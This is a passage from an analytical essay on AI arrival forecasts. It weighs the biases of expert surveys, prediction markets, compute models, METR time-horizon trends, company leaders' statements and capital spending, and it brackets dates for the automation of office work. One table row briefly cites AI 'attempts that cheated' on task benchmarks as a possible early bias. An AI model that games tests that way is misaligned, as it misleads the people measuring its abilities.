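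That same month, Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations a later range for a similar kind of AI. He said it would take two, three or maybe four years, which meant 2027 to 2029, and put his confidence at 70–80%. Anthropic had given the earlier date to policymakers it was trying to persuade, but the difference could also come from loose speech. Someone checking Anthropic's record in 2028 could judge it wrong or still on course, depending on which statement they used.

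Redwood Research treats the official forecast as a 50% chance. It would call the forecast false if, by July 2027, AI clearly couldn't automate AI research, other scientific work that people can do remotely, or most remote office jobs. Redwood itself estimated about a 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027.

If the forecast failed, that would be only weak evidence for Redwood Research's estimate of 6% over Anthropic's 50%. Failure has a 94% chance if Redwood Research is right and a 50% chance if Anthropic is right, a ratio of less than two to one. Success would favour Anthropic's estimate more strongly, by more than eight to one (50% to 6%).

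Progress has already weakened Redwood Research's main argument, which relied on METR's long-run trend. That trend implied a 50% time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring. Redwood Research also calculated that Anthropic's forecast would require research engineers to be working about 1.8 times as fast by March 2026. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff that month, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and greater output is not quite the same as faster engineering.

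However, on the same projected path, AI fully automates research engineering by December 2026. People still controlled Anthropic's research when METR investigated the company that autumn. Redwood Research may have expected progress too late even if Anthropic expected it too early.

### Capital spending as a forecast

A company also reveals something about its expectations when it builds data centres and buys chips. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to raise their combined capital spending from $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026, an increase of 77% (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Sarma and colleagues point out that no earlier AI boom came close to this scale. The most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade.

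Spending is harder to fake than a forecast, because a company that builds too early loses money. It also indicates roughly when companies expect to benefit. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return, $725 billion of spending has to earn about $191 billion a year over those five years, so the companies must expect large benefits soon. But $191 billion is less than 1% of the world economy, so ordinary commercial success would be enough to justify the spending, just as it would be enough to justify high share prices.

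Fear of a rival can also justify spending when a company thinks early arrival is unlikely. Suppose a data centre programme costs $200 billion and ordinary customers will return $150 billion of that if transformative AI doesn't arrive while the equipment is useful. If it does arrive, the programme returns $400 billion. With $p$ as the chance of arrival in time, the company breaks even when

$$400p + 150(1-p) = 200$$

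which gives a probability of 20%. Now suppose that a company without the data centres would also lose an existing business worth $600 billion to a rival if transformative AI arrived. Building them saves that business, so the 400 becomes 1,000 and the break-even probability falls to about 6%. If ordinary customers would return the full $200 billion, the company should build even if it sees no chance of early arrival.

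The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why an outsider can't infer from the spending that the companies think transformative AI will probably arrive soon. Sarma and colleagues say one possible motive is fear of losing to a competitor, and add that these companies have few other investments as attractive. Falling costs may be another reason. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of a given level of AI ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that companies had responded by spending more because the same money now bought a better model.

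Spending can also understate what a company expects. A firm that is confident of transformative AI in 2028 may still limit its spending, because it could run out of money if customers arrive a year late. This matters more for a young company that depends on investors than for the four largest spenders, which have other profitable businesses. Treating those four companies' total spending as a forecast of transformative AI is therefore more likely to give a date that is too early. The evidence for this bias is mostly economic reasoning, since nobody can observe the probability each board had in mind.

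### Why statements and spending aren't independent

A leader's early forecast and the company's large budget often aren't independent evidence, because the same people produce both. A leader who wrongly expects AGI in three years will say so in interviews and also approve the data centres.

Forecasts and spending can also cause each other. Early forecasts help a company raise money, and once it has committed the money, its leaders have to defend the decision to shareholders. Rivals then raise their budgets to keep up. Sarma and colleagues describe this circularity but still rate capital investment as a highly robust signal, partly because they consider it independent. The circularity is a good reason to lower that rating. The four companies' budgets also aren't four separate forecasts, since each company responds to the other three.

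Forecasts of early AGI could become more accurate if they attract money that speeds up research. Chip companies similarly used Moore's Law, the observation that chips improve at a steady rate, as a shared plan for research and investment, and Gordon Moore himself said it became more or less self-fulfilling. Faster research would reduce the forecasts' bias toward early dates, but the spending still wouldn't be independent evidence for them.

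Statements and spending share so many causes that we should expect them to agree even when both are wrong. We would learn more from a disagreement. If a company's leader kept predicting AGI within two years while the company cancelled orders for chips it would need by then, the cancellations would be good evidence that the company no longer believed the forecast, unless it had run short of money.

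## Comparing the direction of bias across methods

Company leaders' statements and company budgets probably both make transformative AI look closer than it is, so checking one against the other reveals little. It would be better to check them against a method whose forecasts tend to be too late. The table gives the likely direction of each method's bias in forecasting its own target. "Moderate" confidence means that resolved forecasts or measured inputs support the direction, and "low" means that the support is mostly a plausible mechanism or mixed evidence.

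| Method | Target | Current date | Main early bias | Main late bias | Net sign and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey | HLMI | 2042 | Overlooking the hardest tasks | Out-of-date knowledge of AI systems | Unknown |
| Expert panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | About 2057 (2050 if it happens before 2100) | Overlooking work that tests don't cover | Staying close to the status quo | Late, low |
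| Metaculus | Four tests, including robotics | November 2030 | AI enthusiasts choose to take part | Users leave old forecasts in place | Unknown |
| Kalshi | Any company announces AGI | 71% before 2030 | Nobody gains by correcting keen bettors | Money may be worth less after AGI | Unknown |
| Real interest rates | Economic boom | No single date | Other causes of high rates look like optimism about AI | Investors ignore AI or expect unequal gains | Unknown |
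| Cotra's compute model | Transformative AI | 2052 | Assuming that computing power is enough | Underestimating algorithmic progress | Late, moderate |
| Updated compute model | Full economic automation | 2030 | Assuming that computing power is enough | Leaving out cheaper routes | Unknown |
| Task-length trend | A month of software work at 50% success | Mid-2027 to spring 2028 | Counting attempts that cheated | Missing recent acceleration | Late, low |
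| AI Futures Project | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Extending one company's recent pace | Underestimating how much AI speeds up research | Early, low |
| Base rates | AGI | 20% by 2100 | Comparing AGI with projects that succeeded | Ignoring today's systems | Late, low |
| Long-run growth curve | Growth of 30% a year | 2043 | Assuming that population still grows with output | AI could speed up growth sooner | Early, low |
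| Steady growth trend | Growth of 30% a year | Never | None | Past data include no AI workers | Late, if it ever happens |
| Company leaders | Nobel-level AI in several fields | January 2027 to January 2028 | Early dates attract money and recruits | Early dates may invite regulation | Early, moderate |
| Capital spending and share prices | Profits from AI | No single date | Ordinary profits would also explain them | Companies may hold back in case customers arrive late | Early, low |

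The direction is unknown for five of the 14 rows, because those methods have plausible biases in both directions and nobody has measured how large those biases are. The confidence rating for the expert panel is low because its resolved forecasts concern benchmarks and revenue rather than AGI. All the dates were public before anybody could assign these directions, so it's worth checking that each reason would still apply if the method had given a different date.

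The direction of bias in the task-length trend depends on what a forecaster uses it to predict. The long-run trend has predicted slower growth in task length than METR went on to measure. It will probably give too early a date for transformative AI, since most of the tasks involve software and a program can grade the answers.

### Bracketing the automation of office work

The expert panel and the AI Futures Project forecast similar events, and their biases probably run in opposite directions. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. At the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues forecast AI that can automate all white-collar work. They give a 35–65% chance that it arrives before 2028, which puts their median near the start of that year. If the panel's forecast is too late and the AI Futures Project's is too early, AI of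 this kind will arrive between about 2028 and 2057.

Some of that 29-year gap arises because the two forecasts have different targets. The panel's date includes the time it takes most panelists to agree, and the AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown. Allowing three years for each difference would narrow the bracket to 2031–2054, which is still far too wide to plan around.

Other forecasts fall inside the bracket, but they can't narrow it unless we know whether they are too early or too late. For example, the researchers' date for HLMI is 2042. HLMI includes physical work, so it should come no earlier than the automation of office work. If we knew that 2042 was too late, we could lower the upper end of the bracket to that year. Knowing that it was too early wouldn't raise the lower end, because AI could still automate office work long before it could do every physical task.

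Choosing the two methods whose direction of bias is best supported doesn't help much either. Company leaders' forecasts extend to January 2028 and Cotra's median is 2052, so the bracket is 24 years wide. The two methods' targets are also further apart, since an AI could match Nobel laureates before it transformed the economy. For growth of 30% a year, the bracket runs from 2043 to never, and even 2043 isn't a safe lower bound.

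The targets match much more closely for METR's time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts of 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success. Mythos Preview's horizon was 3.1 hours in spring 2026, so reaching eight hours requires about 1.4 doublings. That would happen in autumn 2026 if each doubling takes four months, or in early 2027 if each takes seven.

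These dates are only one to four years apart, but the true date may not fall between them. Most reasons for expecting the task-length trend to predict dates that are too early concern the difference between software tests and other work, which doesn't matter when the target is itself a software test. If the trend and the panel both predict dates that are too late, the eight-hour horizon should arrive before early 2027, and the panel's later dates add no information. Aligning the targets has removed much of the disagreement between the methods, along with the opposition between their biases.

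### What changes if one sign is wrong

The direction of the AI Futures Project's bias is especially doubtful. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the growth of METR's 80% time horizon with two of the group's own projections. The horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory the group originally published, which contained an error. The first comparison shows almost no bias, while the second shows a clear bias towards predicting progress too early. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, at about $20 billion compared with a forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation was behind.

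The newest evidence also weakens the case that the bias is toward early dates. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AI-driven speedup METR estimated at Anthropic is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That calculation is very uncertain because it relies on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if progress at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

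If the AI Futures Project's date is late instead of early, both forecasts are late, and AI would be able to automate office work before 2028, with no lower bound on the date. If both forecasts are early, the date is after 2057, with no upper bound. Reversing the direction of one forecast's bias therefore moves the answer from a 29-year range to either within about a year or more than 30 years away.

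Suppose there is a 70% chance that the AI Futures Project is early and a 75% chance that the panel is late, and that these judgments are independent. Ignoring noise, we can rule out the case where the AI Futures Project is late and the panel is early, because the event can't happen both before 2028 and after 2057. The chance that the truth is inside the bracket is then

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.75}{1 - 0.3 \times 0.25} \approx 57\%$$

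with a 24% chance that it is before 2028 and a 19% chance that it is after 2057. If both signs were 90% likely to be right, the chance of being inside would rise to 82%.

Saying that a forecast of 2028 is probably early is the same as saying that the event will probably happen after 2028. A reader who thinks that 24% is far too high for arrival before 2028 therefore can't use that belief as evidence of bias without assuming the answer. Confidence in the direction of a method's bias has to come from the method's record or from a known flaw, and there is still little evidence of either kind.

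Two forecasts with opposite biases can also share an error. For example, both dates could be too early if AI stopped improving as companies added computing power.

### What a shared shift towards earlier dates shows

The methods agree much more on the direction of recent revisions than on a date. Sarma and colleagues point out that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal". They rate the robustness of the shift as high and that of specific dates as low. These ratings cover how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurately it predicts when transformative AI will arrive.

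There is a good argument for treating the two differently. In the earlier model, a method's date $d$ is the true date $T$ plus bias $b$ and noise $e$. When the method gives a new date for the same event, the revision is

$$d_{\text{new}} - d_{\text{old}} = (b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}) + (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

A constant bias cancels out when a method's new forecast is compared with its previous one. If a survey always gives dates 15 years too late and a company leader always gives dates five years too early, both forecasts can still shift by the right amount after the same discovery. A revision shared across methods can therefore be informative even though their biases differ.

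However, $T$ cancels out too, so the revision alone can't show when AI will arrive. Dates can move earlier because a late bias has shrunk or because an early bias has grown. Deciding between these explanations requires other evidence, such as forecasts that have resolved.

The argument also depends on the methods being independent, but several of them respond to the same news. Suppose a method's forecast has an 80% chance of moving earlier if AGI is closer than people thought, and a 40% chance if it isn't. One move earlier favours the first possibility by two to one. Three independent moves favour it by $2^3$, or eight to one. If all three forecasts move only in response to the same news, the evidence favours it by only two to one.

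The evidence falls between these extremes. Most of the change in researchers' forecast date for HLMI came around the launch of ChatGPT, which also influenced forecasters on prediction platforms. Compute models are more independent, because much of their revision came from measurements of algorithmic progress. However, Cotra also moved her date earlier by choosing an easier milestone.

Some of the other agreement that Sarma and colleagues cite adds little. They note that forecast dates moved earlier under several definitions of AGI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for example, the date for HLMI moved earlier, and so did the date for the automation of all occupations. But the researchers who answered the two questions came from the same population and had seen the same news. Sarma and colleagues also mention an "independent" European assessment, which they describe as reviewing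 the same evidence. A second review can catch mistakes in the first, but it doesn't add new observations of AI progress.

The size of the shift depends on whether people measure it in years remaining or by the forecast date. Portfolio reports that researchers thought HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. The time remaining fell by 27 years, but eight of those years had passed, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier. 80,000 Hours reports that the mean Metaculus estimate for AGI fell from 50 years away to five in four years, which moved the forecast date about 41 years earlier.

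The direction can also depend on the period. For example, the Metaculus median moved later during 2025. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge such reversals, but reply that Daniel Kokotajlo's move from about 2027 to 2030 is small compared with the change since medians of 2050 or later were common. That is a fair defence of the long-run shift, but it doesn't mean that the next revision should also be earlier, because the direction of an unbiased forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable.

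If several forecasters rely on the same inaccurate measurement, they can all give the same wrong year. They can also copy one another, which economists call an *information cascade*. Each person gives weight to what others have said, so later forecasts repeat earlier ones but look like new evidence. Even methods that seem unrelated can share part of a calculation. Cotra's model and Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimate the required computing power in different ways, but both turn it into a date by projecting prices, spending and improvements in algorithms. If algorithms improve faster than both projections, both dates will be too late.

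80,000 Hours draws a more cautious conclusion from similar evidence in its 2025 review of five expert groups with "different weaknesses". The groups gave these dates for a 25% chance of AGI:

- company leaders: 2026
- Metaculus forecasters: 2027
- Samotsvety superforecasters: about 2029
- published AI researchers: about 2032
- superforecasters in the 2022 tournament: 2047

The review notes that every group had shortened its estimates, but treats none of them as especially reliable. It concludes that expert opinion can neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

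That conclusion fits the evidence better than a claim of convergence, though the five groups are less varied than they seem. Three consist of people with good records of forecasting short-range political and economic questions, so they would all be wrong if that skill didn't transfer to AGI. One of Samotsvety's leaders, Eli Lifland, also worked on *AI 2027*. The review lists the groups' weaknesses but doesn't give a net direction of bias for most of them, so giving every group some weight is a reasonable way to stay uncertain, but the average isn't necessarily less biased than the individual forecasts.

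### Whether late errors on benchmarks carry over to arrival

The case for a late bias in expert forecasts comes mostly from short-run questions, so it matters whether the same errors affect forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. One reason to expect that they do is that forecasters approach both kinds of question with the same habits. Someone who expects a fast trend in test scores to slow down will probably expect the same of progress towards AGI. The errors could be larger in forecasts of arrival, because a mistake about the rate of progress accumulates over a longer period.

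Recent results in mathematics support this view, since they go beyond tests with known answers. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, according to Todd, the median forecast for AI solving a major open problem was about 2054. If OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations holds, that forecast was 28 years too late. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving difficult test problems and having new insights. People who underestimated AI's benchmark scores in mathematics seem to have underestimated its progress in mathematical research as well. However, formal validation of the proof could take several years.

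The acceleration at Anthropic is further evidence of this kind, because it concerns research inside a company rather than test scores. Lifland and colleagues call the AI-driven part of it "very unexpected". In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in their group, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027. This is evidence of a late bias in their earlier forecasts only if METR's estimate is right, and METR was guessing when it put AI's share of the acceleration at about 80%.

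The opposing argument is that benchmarks improve long before the economy changes. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. In the United States, employment in the sectors most exposed to AI has grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but wages there haven't fallen. Some researchers in the Cybernews poll reported by Playtech think AGI already exists. If they are right by the poll's definition, AGI has arrived without transforming the economy.

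Correct forecasts of small economic effects are weak evidence that the forecast dates for transformation are unbiased. Someone who expects transformation in 2032 and someone who expects it in 2070 could both have predicted little change by 2026. Todd, for example, made that prediction while arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

Forecasts of revenue and adoption provide a better test because they can be checked before the whole economy changes. So far, most of the errors have also come from predicting change too late. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast most benchmarks well, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, but underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. If accurate benchmark forecasts led people to expect economic effects too soon, their revenue forecasts should have been too high.

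However, AI revenue is a poor measure of economic transformation. Companies can spend more on AI without reorganising their work, and a product can sell well without raising output much. The evidence that late errors carry over is therefore reasonably good for technical ability in fields where people can check the answer, weaker for AGI, and weakest for the economy as a whole.

The way errors in near-term forecasts carry over to AGI forecasts could matter more than whether they carry over at all. The panel's experts expected the eight-hour horizon about four years ahead, in 2030, and their conditional median for AGI was 2050. Suppose AI reaches the eight-hour horizon in early 2027. If all the experts' dates are three years too late, their AGI date should move to 2047. If progress is instead taking about a fifth as long as they expected, the 24-year wait for AGI shrinks to about five years,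 and the date becomes 2031.

The second correction assumes that AI will beat expectations on work requiring judgment by as much as it has on software. METR's finding that models are weaker at such work is a reason to doubt this. Even if the correction is right for AGI, it might not be right for transformation. If AGI arrived in 2031 and the economic effects took another 20 years, as at the shorter end of the range for factory electrification, they would come around 2051, close to the panel's original date for AGI.
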